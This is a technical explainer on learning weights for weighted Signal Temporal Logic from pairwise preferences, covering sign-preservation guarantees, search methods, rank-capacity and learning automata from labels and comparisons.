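An expert may have written the complete formula, including its numbers, and still not know which of two allowed rides a passenger would prefer. For example, the formula "the gap is always at least 2 m, and the speed is always at most 12 m/s" ranks the earlier rides A and B as equal, even though the passenger prefers A. Ride A has margins of 3 for the gap and 1 for the speed, and ride B has margins of 1 and 3, so both have a robustness of 1, the smaller margin. Weights can break this tie without changing which rides the formula allows.

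### From chosen weights to learned weights

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced weighted STL (WSTL). WSTL gives a positive weight to each part of an "and" or "or", and to each moment in the window of an "always" or "eventually". The user supplies all the weights. In one example, a car must reach a green area within seven time steps, avoid a blocked stretch of road and stay in its lane. No trajectory can do all three. If avoiding the blocked stretch has a larger weight than staying in the lane, a trajectory that leaves the lane ranks above one that drives through the blockage.

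They allow any way of combining weights and values in which the result for "and" or "always" has the same sign as the smallest value among the parts, and the result for "or" or "eventually" has the same sign as the largest. Some weighted averages meet this requirement. An average can give a signal a higher value for satisfying a condition at three moments instead of one, which a weighted maximum cannot do if the same moment determines the value in both cases.

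Their own min/max version rescales each operator's weights to add up to 1. For an "and", it multiplies the value of a part with rescaled weight p by 1 − p if the value is positive and by p if it is negative, so a heavily weighted part is more likely to be the minimum in both cases. For example, if two parts have weights of 4 and 2, which become 2/3 and 1/3, the first part determines the score both when a signal satisfies each part by 0.25 (0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.083) and when it violates each by 0.25 (−0.25 × 2/3 ≈ −0.167).

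Mehdipour and colleagues left learning the weights to future work. Karagulle and colleagues point out in their driving study that ordinary users would struggle to interpret such weights, let alone choose them. Other researchers had already used neural networks to learn weights for classifying time series. Karagulle and colleagues learn weights from comparisons, using a simpler version of the logic in which each weight just multiplies a value.

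### Multiplicative weights

Weighted robustness, r(s, φ, t), follows the same steps as ordinary robustness:

- Predicates and "not" work as before.
- For "φ₁ and φ₂", multiply the value of each part by its weight and take the smaller product. For "φ₁ or φ₂", take the larger.
- For "always[a,b] φ", multiply the value of φ at each moment in the window by that moment's weight and take the minimum. For "eventually[a,b] φ", take the maximum.
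- For "φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂", each possible moment t′ has two weights. One multiplies the value of φ₂ at t′, and the other multiplies the lowest value of φ₁ before t′. The remaining steps are the same as without weights.

If every weight is 1, this gives ordinary robustness.

As calculated in the background section, the formula "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)" has a robustness of 2 for the signal s₁ = [1, −1, −2, −2], s₂ = [1, 1, 1, 2]. Karagulle and colleagues continue this example by giving the four moments weights [1.5, 0.3, 3, 1.2] and the two conditions weights [1, 2].

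| Time | 1 × (−s₁) | 2 × s₂ | Smaller of the two | Weight of the moment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The largest product is 6, so the weighted robustness is 6. With the weights, time 2 determines the result instead of time 3, because time 2 has a larger weight.

With this simpler rule, a larger weight no longer always means greater importance. Let g be the weight on the gap and h the weight on the speed. Ride A scores min(3g, h) and ride B scores min(g, 3h), so A ranks higher exactly when h is larger than g. Even if the passenger chose A for its large gap, the learner has to put the larger weight on speed. The larger weight raises A's small speed margin, so that margin lowers A's score less. In Mehdipour and colleagues' version, the learner would respond to the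 same answer by putting the larger weight on the gap.

This matters if the car has to break one of the conditions. With h larger than g, a ride that exceeds the speed limit by 1 m/s ranks below one that falls short of the gap by 1 m, even though the passenger chose A because she cares about the gap. Participants in the driving study compared only lawful rides, and weights learned from such comparisons are unreliable for choosing between violations.

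### Why weights cannot change the sign

For any formula, trajectory and time, weighted and ordinary robustness have the same sign, or both are zero. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, as it is for ordinary robustness. For a predicate, the two values are equal. At each later step, positive weights don't change the signs of the parts they multiply, and the sign of a negation, minimum or maximum depends only on the signs of its entries.

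The claim therefore holds for every formula. A trajectory that satisfies the formula cannot have negative weighted robustness, and one that violates it cannot have positive weighted robustness. No choice of weights can rank a violating trajectory above a satisfying one, though the two can tie if both have a robustness of 0. Karagulle and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that weights also cannot separate trajectories with zero robustness from each other.

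### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee is useful only if the formula states the intended rule. In the driving study, the stop-sign rule as printed requires x − x_stop ≥ 0 while the car is stationary. If x increases as the car moves forward, the car must stop at or beyond the sign. The paper's rule for pedestrian crossings writes "before the crossing" with the opposite inequality, x − x_cross ≤ 0. The difference may be a misprint or a different way of measuring position. But if a learner used a formula with this mistake, every choice of weights would rank a car that stopped beyond the sign above one that stopped before it.

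The proof also requires exact minima and maxima. Smooth approximations make gradient descent possible, but they can change the sign of a value.

A formula is also useless for ranking if every lawful trajectory has a robustness of 0. A condition such as "speed = 0" causes this when it is joined to others with "and" (see the background section). Weights cannot help, because 0 times any weight is 0.

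Karagulle and colleagues instead use a signal that is +∞ when the equality holds and −∞ when it does not. This also works with weights, because multiplying infinity by a positive weight leaves it unchanged. The learner can then rank lawful stops by their other properties, but it cannot distinguish between failures to stop. A car that creeps along at 0.1 m/s gets the same value as one that drives straight past the sign.

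Replacing "v = 0" does not completely fix the stop-sign rule as printed, because the rule also includes "always v ≥ 0", which forbids rolling backwards. The robustness of this part is the lowest weighted speed in the recording. That speed is 0 for any car that stops, so the robustness of the whole rule is still 0. The experiments presumably avoided this problem, since the learned weights did distinguish between lawful stops. Anyone reusing the rule could also replace "v ≥ 0" with a true-or-false signal.

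### Why weights above 1 are unnecessary

The root weights belong to the outermost operator that has weights. In the worked example, these are the four weights on the moments. Doubling all of them doubles the weighted robustness of every trajectory, as from 6 to 12 in the example. The difference between any two trajectories also doubles but keeps its sign, so no ranking changes. Multiplying the root weights by any other positive factor also leaves the rankings unchanged.

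The learner can use this to bring every weight down to 1 or less without changing the ranking. It starts with the innermost weights:

1. The weights on the two conditions are [1, 2]. Dividing both by 2 gives [0.5, 1].
2. To compensate, the learner doubles the weights on the moments, from [1.5, 0.3, 3, 1.2] to [3, 0.6, 6, 2.4]. The robustness is still 6.
3. It divides the weights on the moments by their largest value, 6, which gives [0.5, 0.1, 1, 0.4]. The robustness of every trajectory is now one-sixth of what it was, but their order is the same.

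In a formula with more levels, the learner repeats the first two steps at each level until it reaches the root. Therefore, if any weights order all the pairs correctly, some weights between 0 and 1 do too. A weight cannot be zero, because that would break the guarantee about signs.

The calculation also shows that different weights can have the same effect. In their 2026 paper, Karagulle and colleagues multiply all the weights on the path from the outermost operator to a predicate and call the product a base weight. At time 2, the base weight of the second condition is 3 × 2 = 6 before the first two steps and 6 × 1 = 6 after them. The example has six weights, but the ranking depends only on four ratios, three between the moments and one between the conditions.

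This freedom is harmless when learning from comparisons, which depend only on order, but it causes more trouble when the learner has only examples of good behavior. For such examples, Karagulle and colleagues (2025) suggest maximizing their total weighted robustness. Raising a weight never lowers the robustness of a trajectory that satisfies the formula, so setting every weight to its upper limit is always an optimal solution. The learner therefore cannot infer the relative weights from these examples without another restriction, such as requiring the weights to sum to 1.

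### Counting correctly ordered pairs

The learner looks for weights that give the preferred trajectory a higher weighted robustness in as many pairs as possible. Ties count as mistakes.

Suppose the passenger also sees a third ride, F, with a smallest gap of 4 m and a top speed of 10 m/s. Its margins are 2 and 2. She prefers F to A and A to B. If the gap weight is 1 and the speed weight is h, the three rides score:

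- F: min(2, 2h)
- A: min(3, h)
- B: min(1, 3h)

| Speed weight ÷ gap weight | F above A? | A above B? | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| exactly 1 | yes | tie | 1 |
| between 1 and 2 | yes | yes | 2 |
| exactly 2 | tie | yes | 1 |
| above 2 | no | yes | 1 |

Any speed weight between one and two times the gap weight fits both answers, so the count is the same throughout this range. The count jumps only at the boundaries between ranges, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The slope therefore can't indicate whether to increase or decrease a weight.

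### Random sampling

The simplest method repeatedly draws every weight at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the draw that orders the most pairs correctly. In the example, the speed weight is between one and two times the gap weight in a quarter of all combinations, so ten draws have about a 94% chance of including at least one that fits both answers.

This chance can shrink quickly as formulas get longer. If ten separate pairs of weights each had to fall into such a quarter, only about one draw in a million would succeed. Uniform sampling also rarely produces very uneven weights. Only 0.5% of draws make one particular weight more than 100 times as large as another.

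In the driving study, Karagulle and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights for each training set of 35 comparisons. They also looked for weights that separated the two trajectories in a pair by more than 5% of the range of robustness values across all trajectories. If a controller later uses the formula, a clear separation can help it reflect the person's preferences more reliably. Scaling the root weights changes the separation and the range by the same factor, so it cannot bring a narrow separation above the 5% threshold.

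Random sampling did about as well as gradient descent on the stop-sign task and was much faster. This may be partly because many different weights often produce the same ranking. Starting gradient descent from the best draws did not significantly improve the results. However, 1,000 draws cannot rule out the existence of better weights.

### Gradient descent

To use gradient descent, Karagulle and colleagues first replace the count with a smooth function. Each pair adds the following penalty:

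1 / (1 + exp(M × (r(s⁺) − r(s⁻) − ε))).

Here s⁺ is the preferred trajectory, M is a large number and ε is a small one. The penalty is close to 0 if s⁺ is ahead by clearly more than ε, exactly one half if it is ahead by ε, and close to 1 if it is behind. A larger M makes the total penalty more like a count of mistakes, but it also flattens the curve away from the boundary, which can leave the learner with almost no gradient to follow.

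Increasing all the root weights can reduce this penalty without improving the ranking, because it increases every lead. The loss therefore includes a second term, log(1 + θ × exp(‖W‖² − ‖W_init‖²)), where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, W_init contains their starting values and θ is a small constant. This term discourages the weights from growing much beyond their starting size. It does not keep them positive, because squaring removes the sign, so a program has to check separately that they are positive to keep the guarantee.

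The minima and maxima also need smooth versions. One soft minimum, given by Mehdipour and colleagues, is

−(1/β) × log(e^(−βx₁) + e^(−βx₂)),

which gets closer to the true minimum as β increases. Suppose a lawful ride has margins of 0.1 and 0.1, and an unlawful one has margins of −0.1 and 5. With β = 1, the lawful ride scores about −0.59 and the unlawful ride about −0.11, so the unlawful ride ranks higher. With β = 100, the scores are about 0.09 and −0.10, and the order is correct again.

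After training, a program can put the learned weights back into the formula with exact minima and maxima. If all the weights are positive, this restores the guarantee, although the new values may rank some training pairs differently. A system that keeps using the smooth version has the guarantee only if that version preserves the sign. Karagulle and colleagues suggest testing other smooth versions of robustness, mainly because gradient descent had trouble converging.

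For the stop-sign task, they set β to 10¹⁰, which makes the soft minimum almost exact. They set both ε and θ to 0.01, used a learning rate of 0.00001 and processed the comparisons in batches of five. They ran the method from eleven starting points, ten random and one with every weight equal to 1, and kept the best result. Gradient descent converged so slowly on the more complex pedestrian-crossing formula that they left it out of the experiment.

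### Exact optimization

Karagulle and colleagues (2025) turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find weights with the highest possible count and prove that no other weights do better. However, weighted robustness contains products of unknown weights, which are not linear. The method removes these products in two steps, structural pruning and a logarithm.

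#### Structural pruning

Pruning removes the parts of the calculation that cannot affect the result for a given trajectory. The paper's example uses the formula "eventually[3,5] (0 ≤ σ ≤ 5)" and the signal σ = [5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2]. The first entry is time 0, so the window [3,5] contains the values −1, 4 and 2.

| Time | σ | Margin for σ ≥ 0 | Margin for σ ≤ 5 | Smaller margin | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
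| 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | no |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | yes |

The robustness is 2, the largest of the three smaller margins. Whatever the weights, the value at time 3 stays negative and the values at times 4 and 5 stay positive, so time 3 can never supply the maximum. The algorithm removes that whole branch, including the margin of 6. If w₄ and w₅ are the weights on times 4 and 5, and a and b are the weights on the two conditions, the weighted robustness is

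max(w₄ × min(4a, b), w₅ × min(2a, 3b)).

The weight on time 3 no longer appears. It may still matter for another trajectory, because the algorithm prunes each one separately.

The algorithm starts at the outermost operator and keeps only the branches whose values have the same sign as the overall robustness. It then does the same inside each remaining branch. For a trajectory that satisfies the formula, this removes branches only under "or" and "eventually", assuming "not" appears only in front of predicates. "And" and "always" are positive only when all their parts are, so nothing under them is removed. For a trajectory that violates the formula, branches are removed only under "and" and "always". A ride that satisfies the rule "always (large enough gap and low enough speed)" therefore keeps all its branches, and pruning does not make that problem any smaller.

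#### Logarithms

After pruning, all the remaining values have the same sign. If they are positive, the method takes their logarithms, which turns products into sums. For example, log(w₄ × a × 4) becomes log w₄ + log a + log 4. The unknowns are now the logarithms of the weights, and they enter linearly. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, taking logarithms doesn't change which entry is the minimum or maximum. Exponentiating the solver's results gives the weights.

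Karagulle and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that treating each base weight as a separate unknown can give values that no actual weights could produce. Suppose an "always" over two moments contains two conditions, whose base weights are both 10 at the first moment but 10 and 12.5 at the second. No actual weights fit these values, because the same two condition weights apply at both moments, so the ratio between the base weights must be the same at both.

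If all the remaining values are negative, the method takes the logarithm of their absolute values. It also swaps minima and maxima, because the largest of several negative numbers has the smallest absolute value. For instance, max(−2w₁, −3w₂) equals −min(2w₁, 3w₂). When a person prefers one violating trajectory to another, the preferred one must have the smaller absolute value.

If one trajectory in a pair satisfies the formula and the other violates it, their order is already certain without weights. The solver should not compare their logarithms, because this can rank the violating trajectory higher. For example, a robustness of 0.1 has a logarithm of about −2.3, but the rule for negative values converts a robustness of −0.1 to about +2.3.

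The logarithm also explains why "not" may appear only in front of predicates. The negation of a positive value is negative, so the two cannot both have ordinary logarithms. An expert can rewrite any STL formula in this form, and according to the 2026 paper, the rewriting adds no weights.

#### The mixed-integer program

A minimum or maximum is still not linear, so the program uses variables that can only be 0 or 1 to record which entry determines the result. A standard encoding of m = min(p₁, p₂) uses one such variable, d, and a large constant K:

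- m ≤ p₁ and m ≤ p₂
- m ≥ p₁ − K(1 − d)
- m ≥ p₂ − Kd

If d is 1, the constraints force m to equal p₁. If d is 0, they force it to equal p₂. Another variable, y, records whether a pair is in the correct order. When both trajectories satisfy the formula, it can use the constraint

log r(s⁺) − log r(s⁻) ≥ ε − K(1 − y).

If y is 1, the preferred trajectory must score at least ε higher than the other. If y is 0, the constraint has no effect. The solver maximizes the sum of the y variables, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs.

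For rides F, A and B, the solver has to choose log g and log h so that log h − log g is between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69). One solution is log g = −0.4 and log h = 0, which gives a gap weight of about 0.67 and a speed weight of 1. The rides then score about 1.34, 1 and 0.67, in the order the passenger wants.

The solver can prove that weights are optimal only within chosen numerical limits. K has to be large enough not to exclude valid solutions, which in practice means setting a lower limit on the weights. A range from 0.001 to 1, for example, restricts their logarithms to between −6.9 and 0. The solver also ignores any lead smaller than ε.

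### Guarantees and costs

An exact solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a rule applies two conditions at each of 100 moments, and the program uses one such variable for each entry in a minimum. A single lawful ride then needs 300 of these variables, and a hundred rides need 30,000. Mehdipour and colleagues note that mixed-integer programs for planning with STL also scale poorly with the size and time span of the formula. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022) proposes a more efficient encoding, which might also help with learning weights.

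Karagulle and colleagues reached this limit when they learned weights from Formula 1 results. They gave the solver the best of 10,000 random draws as a starting point and stopped it after four hours. The exact method never returns a worse result than its starting point, but if the solver runs out of time, the count it reaches may not be the best possible.

| | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Exact optimization |
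|---|---|---|---|
| What it optimizes | The count | A smooth approximation of the count | The count |
| Finds the best count | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed if the solver finishes |
| Main cost | Calculating the robustness of every trajectory for every draw | Many small steps from several starting points | Potentially exponential solving time |
| Main difficulty | Good weights may be rare | Flat regions, local optima and slow convergence | Long trajectories and many comparisons |

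All three methods guarantee that a trajectory that violates the formula never ranks above one that satisfies it, as long as the weights are positive and the final ranking uses exact minima and maxima. A poor search doesn't break this guarantee, but it makes the formula less faithful to the person's preferences. For a few dozen comparisons, random sampling is a sensible place to start because it is easy to program and worked well in the driving study.

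The exact method is more useful when the number of correctly ordered pairs stays low. If the best weights found by random sampling order 40 of 50 pairs correctly, better weights may still exist. If an exact solver finishes with the same count, no weights can do better, so either the person's answers contradict each other or the formula cannot express her preferences.

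## Checking whether a formula can express the preferences

In September 2026, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues published a way to study what a formula can express before collecting people's preferences. They take a set of trajectories and ask which rankings of them the formula could produce as its weights vary.

A formula is rank-realizable on a set of trajectories if, for every possible strict ranking of the set, some positive weights produce that ranking. Four trajectories have 24 strict rankings, and ten have about 3.6 million. The rank-capacity of a formula is the size of the largest set on which it is rank-realizable.

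No weights can put a violating trajectory above a satisfying one, so some rankings are impossible. With three satisfying and two violating trajectories, a formula can produce at most 3! × 2! = 12 of the 120 possible rankings. The rest of this section considers only trajectories that satisfy the formula.

### How rank-capacity compares with VC dimension

Rank-capacity resembles the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "yes if the number is above c", where c can vary, has a VC dimension of 1. It can label a single number either way, but it cannot label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

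Both measures require only one favorable set of the given size, so a formula with a rank-capacity of 10 may still be unable to produce every order of a particular set of three trajectories. The main difference is that VC dimension considers the 2ⁿ ways to label n points, while rank-capacity considers the n! ways to order them. If the label is whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, varying the weights of a fixed formula never changes any label, so the VC dimension is 0 however large the rank-capacity is.

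Cibulka and Kynčl (2011), in *Tight bounds on the maximum size of a set of permutations*, study a more closely related measure, which they credit to Raz. For a collection of rankings of the same n items, this measure is the largest k for which some k of the items appear in all k! orders. They show that if k stays fixed while n grows, the size of the collection can grow only slightly faster than exponentially, much more slowly than n! does. A formula with a small rank-capacity can therefore produce only a tiny share of the possible rankings of a long list.

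### A formula that produces six of 24 rankings

The 2026 paper uses the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four trajectories that last a single moment, so each is just a point: P = (8, 1/8), Q = (2, 1/2), R = (1/2, 2) and S = (1/8, 8). If the weights are a for x and b for y, a point scores min(ax, by). As with the gap and speed weights earlier, only their ratio k = b/a matters. With a = 1, the scores are:

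- P: min(8, k/8)
- Q: min(2, k/2)
- R: min(1/2, 2k)
- S: min(1/8, 8k)

As k rises, R overtakes S at k = 1/16 and Q overtakes S at k = 1/4. At k = 1, P overtakes S and Q overtakes R. P then overtakes R at k = 4 and Q at k = 16.

| k | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | S, R, Q, P |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | R, S, Q, P |
| 1/4 to 1 | R, Q, S, P |
| 1 to 4 | Q, R, P, S |
| 4 to 16 | Q, P, R, S |
| above 16 | P, Q, R, S |

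This gives six strict rankings, calculated here from the definitions. The paper lists seven, two of which would need k to be both above and below 1.

As weight moves from x to y, two points change order once if one has the larger x and the other the larger y, and never if one is larger in both. Four points form six pairs, so their ranking can change at most six times, giving at most seven rankings. Here, two changes coincide at k = 1. Moving P to (8, 1/7) would separate them and add a seventh ranking.

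By the same argument, three points can be ranked in at most four of the six possible orders, so the rank-capacity of this formula is exactly 2. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) find the same numbers for a different kind of score, where a person ranks items by their distance from an ideal point. With this score, four items on a line have seven possible rankings, and in d dimensions every order is possible only for d + 1 items or fewer.

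### Joining the formula to itself

The formula "(x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" has the same Boolean meaning as "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0". But each copy has its own weights, and the score is the larger of the two copies' values. Suppose the first copy has weights of 1/2 on x and 8 on y, the second has 8 on x and 1/2 on y, and the weights on the "or" are 1.

| Point | First copy: x/2 | First copy: 8y | Second copy: 8x | Second copy: y/2 | Score |
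|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | **1** | 64 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Q | **1** | 4 | 16 | 1/4 | 1 |
| R | 1/4 | 16 | 4 | **1** | 1 |
| S | 1/16 | 64 | **1** | 4 | 1 |

All four points tie with a score of 1, each determined by a different column. Multiplying the weight in one column by a factor between 1/4 and 1 therefore changes only one point's score, which becomes equal to that factor. The other entries in each row are at least 4 or at most 1/4, so they never determine the score.

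Any four different factors in this range give a strict ranking, and they can be in any order, so all 24 rankings are possible. For example, a passenger might like the extreme points best and rank the four points P, S, R, Q. The original formula can't produce this ranking, because P beats Q only if k is above 16 and S beats R only if k is below 1/16. The new formula produces it with factors of 1 for P, 0.8 for S, 0.6 for R and 0.4 for Q. The weights become 0.2 and 8 in the first copy and 6.4 and 0.3 in the second.

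Joining the copies with "and" would not help. The score would be the smallest of four products, two containing x and two containing y. Only the smaller weight on x and the smaller weight on y could affect it, so the ranking would depend only on the ratio of those two weights, and the same six rankings would be possible.

### The test for rank-realizability

The table of ties also shows how the general test works. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues look for weights that meet three requirements:

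- Every trajectory has a weighted robustness of exactly 1.
- A single predicate at a single moment determines each trajectory's value. They call this the critical pair.
- No two trajectories have the same critical pair.

If such weights exist, a small change to the total weight on one critical pair should move one trajectory up or down without moving the others. The learner could then put the trajectories in any order, as with P, Q, R and S.

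A MILP searches for these weights. For each trajectory, it has two binary variables for every part of the formula at every time step. Setting the first to 1 forces that part's value to be at most 1, and setting the second to 1 forces it to be at least 1. Both are set to 1 for the whole formula, so its value is exactly 1.

The constraints then pass these limits down through the formula. If an "and" or "always" has a value of exactly 1, all its parts must be at least 1 and exactly one must also be at most 1. If an "or" or "eventually" has a value of exactly 1, all its parts must be at most 1 and exactly one must also be at least 1. Following the part that meets both limits at each level leads to one predicate at one moment, called the critical pair. Another constraint allows each pair to be critical for at most one trajectory.

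The solver maximizes a margin ε that separates the critical values from the others, and the trajectories pass the check if the largest ε is positive. The pruning and logarithms described in the previous section keep the constraints linear.

### When shared weights invalidate a pass

The argument for the test assumes that the total weight on each critical pair can change independently. This is true of the two copies joined by "or", but it can fail if a formula applies the same condition weights at several moments. The following counterexample is an original calculation.

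The formula "always[0,1] (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" has weights w₀ and w₁ on its two moments and weights a and b on its two conditions. Suppose four trajectories have these values:

| Trajectory | x at time 0 | y at time 0 | x at time 1 | y at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| L | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| M | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| N | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

When every weight is 1, each trajectory scores 1 and has its own critical pair, and all the other values are 10, far from that score, so the set passes. But the total weights on the critical pairs are w₀a, w₀b, w₁a and w₁b. If a is at least as large as b, K scores at least as high as L, and M at least as high as N. If b is larger, both relations reverse, so no weights can put K above L and N above M at once. Checking the remaining cases leaves only 8 of the 24 rankings possible.

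After a pass, a program should therefore use routine linear algebra to check that the logarithms of the critical weights can change independently. Without this check, the paper's capacity figures for formulas with time windows are provisional. Its figures for formulas about a single moment don't need the check, because every predicate in them has its own weight.

### Results for a robot task

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues tried the test on a robot that starts at (1, 1) in a 10 by 10 room. The robot must visit the bottom-right or top-left region within the first ten seconds, then reach the top right within the next ten and stay there. It must always avoid a square obstacle near the middle. They generated twelve trajectories that satisfy this rule, each with randomly chosen weights.

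The test failed on these twelve. The paper attributes this to several of the trajectories being nearly the same throughout, which makes it hard to put them in every possible order.

To calculate the rank-capacity of the same formula, they let the solver choose the trajectories as well as the weights. They report a capacity of at least 45, the largest number for which the solver returned an answer within an hour. This doesn't contradict the failure on twelve, because the solver could choose 45 very different trajectories. It could also ignore the robot's dynamics, so a trajectory could jump across the room between two samples, while a real robot needs time to accelerate and turn. If the trajectories had to be ones that a real robot could drive, the capacity might be well below 45.

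### Why a failed test proves nothing

The test checks for one particular arrangement, in which all the trajectories tie and each has its own critical pair. A formula without this arrangement might still produce every ranking, using unrelated weights for each one, so a failed test doesn't show that some ranking is impossible. The paper's only complete method is to run the weight-fitting program from the previous section once for every ranking, which means 479,001,600 runs for twelve trajectories.

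Some rankings are easy to prove impossible. If "not" appears only in front of predicates, and one trajectory has at least as large a margin as a second for every predicate at every moment, no weights can rank the second higher. Among the earlier rides with gap margins at two moments, ride D had 1 m and 5 m, while ride C had 1 m at both, so C can tie with D but never beat it. A program can quickly check every pair this way, but finding no such pair doesn't prove that all rankings are possible, as the points P, Q, R and S show.

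Numerical rewards have similar limits. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward function, which scores each step independently of earlier ones, can express some partial orders over trajectories. Their algorithms take a desired order and either construct a suitable reward or correctly determine that none exists. This answer is firmer than the rank-realizability test's, but it applies to one order rather than all of them.

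### How rewriting changes rank-capacity

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues also measured how much a formula gains from copies of itself. They started with the formula φ, "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" at a single moment.

| Formula | Copies of φ | Largest capacity found |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 2 |
| φ or φ | 2 | 2 |
| φ and φ | 2 | 4 |
| (φ or φ) and (φ or φ) | 4 | 4 |
| φ and φ and φ and φ | 4 | 8 |
| two copies of the fourth formula, joined by "or" | 8 | 6 |

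Here "and" helps but "or" doesn't, which is the reverse of the four-point example. An "or" of two "or"s is a longer "or", in which only the largest weight on each variable matters. The longest formula in the table also has a lower figure than one with half as many copies, so adding copies and alternating the operators does not reliably raise the figure.

They then required the condition to hold throughout a window, with ψ = "always[0,T] (x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0)".

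| Formula | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ψ | 2 | 6 |
| ψ or ψ | 4 | 12 |
| ψ and ψ | 4 | 12 |
| (ψ or ψ) and (ψ or ψ) | 8 | 24 |
| ψ or ψ or ψ or ψ | 8 | 24 |

Now both operators help, and the figure doubles each time the number of copies doubles. A longer window also increases it, because it adds moments that can determine a trajectory's value. The paper presents all these figures as lower bounds, and those for ψ also need the check for shared weights. It leaves open which rewritings help in general.

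### What to do when a formula fails the test

If a formula fails the test, a practitioner should first fit weights to the answers she actually has, because the formula only has to express the passenger's one set of preferences. In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues did this for the same robot task, using ten trajectories in five pairs. Five separate pairs allow only 32 combinations of answers, while ten trajectories can be ranked in 3.6 million ways. They learned weights from one set of answers, from the same set with one answer reversed, and from the set with all five reversed. The three learned formulas led the robot along different paths.

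If an exact solver finishes and some pairs are still in the wrong order, the expert can check whether the passenger preferred a trajectory that is no better than the other one on any condition at any moment. If she did, either she made a mistake or she is judging by something the formula leaves out. In the second case, the expert needs to add a new condition, because copies of the existing ones can't capture what is missing.

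The new condition can be loose enough that every acceptable trajectory meets it, so that it affects only the ranking. For example, the formula that Karagulle and colleagues wrote for Formula 1 races requires a starting position of at most 20. Every car on the grid meets this condition, but cars that start nearer the front meet it by a larger margin. A limit of 21 would have been slightly better, because under the limit of 20 the car in 20th place has a margin of 0, which no weight can change.

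If no such pair explains the errors, the expert can try joining part of the formula to a copy of itself and fitting the weights again. The formula still accepts exactly the same trajectories, but the weights become harder to interpret. In the example with P, S, R and Q, x has a small weight in one copy and a large weight in the other, so neither weight alone shows how much the passenger cares about x.

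### Capacity and overfitting

Each answer also determines less of the ranking when the formula is more flexible. Suppose the passenger prefers P to Q. Under the original formula, k must then be above 16, so this answer determines the whole ranking and predicts her other five comparisons. If any of those predictions is wrong, the expert finds out that the formula doesn't fit her preferences. Under the version with two copies, the same answer leaves 12 of the 24 rankings possible and doesn't by itself predict any of the other five comparisons.

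Finding her exact ranking also takes more comparisons. By the counting argument used earlier for fifteen approaches, which Jamieson and Nowak also use, the worst case takes at least three comparisons for the original formula and at least five for the rewritten one. If every ranking of twelve trajectories is possible, it takes at least 29.

A formula that is rank-realizable on the training trajectories can fit any consistent set of strict answers about them, even if the person ranked them at random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the formula has captured the person's preferences. The weights may reflect chance patterns in the training set and fail on new trajectories. High capacity is not the only cause of overfitting. In the Formula 1 experiment, the version with fewer conditions, which left out lap times, overfitted most. It is therefore better to start with a small formula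 that contains the conditions people are likely to care about, and to add copies only when its errors show they are needed.

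## Learning the specification itself from labels and comparisons

If nobody can write even a template, the learner also has to find the structure of the specification. Shah and colleagues search for a DFA. Someone still has to list the events to record, but the person who knows the task only labels single trajectories and compares pairs of them.

### Narrowing down the candidates

The learner repeats the following steps:

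1. It keeps the candidates that fit every answer so far. A candidate fits a label if it gives the same verdict. It fits a comparison unless it accepts the worse trajectory and rejects the better one.
2. It chooses a trajectory to label or a pair to compare.
3. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer.

The learner can also propose a complete automaton for the answerer to confirm or refute with a counterexample, which is called an equivalence question.

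The same steps work for any set of candidates, including the grid of journey times and distances described earlier. But the set of automata is infinite, so the learner prefers the smallest automaton that fits the answers. Even with only three states and three events, there are 157,464 ways to fill in the transitions and choose the accepting states. With four of each there are about 69 billion, although many of these automata behave identically.

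A learner that prefers small automata needs labels. The smallest DFAs have a single state and accept either everything or nothing. By the cut-point argument, no comparison can rule out either of these, so a learner that made only comparison queries would never move on to larger automata.

### A comparison that removes an automaton

In the robot task that Shah and colleagues use, a robot that has crossed a water tile must visit a dryer tile before it recharges. The following example is an original calculation based on that rule, which needs three states:

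| State | water | dryer | recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start, accepting) | Wet | Dry | Dry |
| Wet (accepting) | Wet | Dry | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Suppose the learner has five candidates and can ask about any of three routes. Route P goes straight to the recharging tile. Route Q visits the dryer, then water, then the recharging tile. Route R visits water, then the dryer, then the recharging tile.

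| Candidate | States | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is acceptable | 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Nothing is acceptable | 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Never enter water | 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Visit a dryer before the first recharge | 3 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Dry off between water and recharging | 3 | accepts | rejects | accepts |

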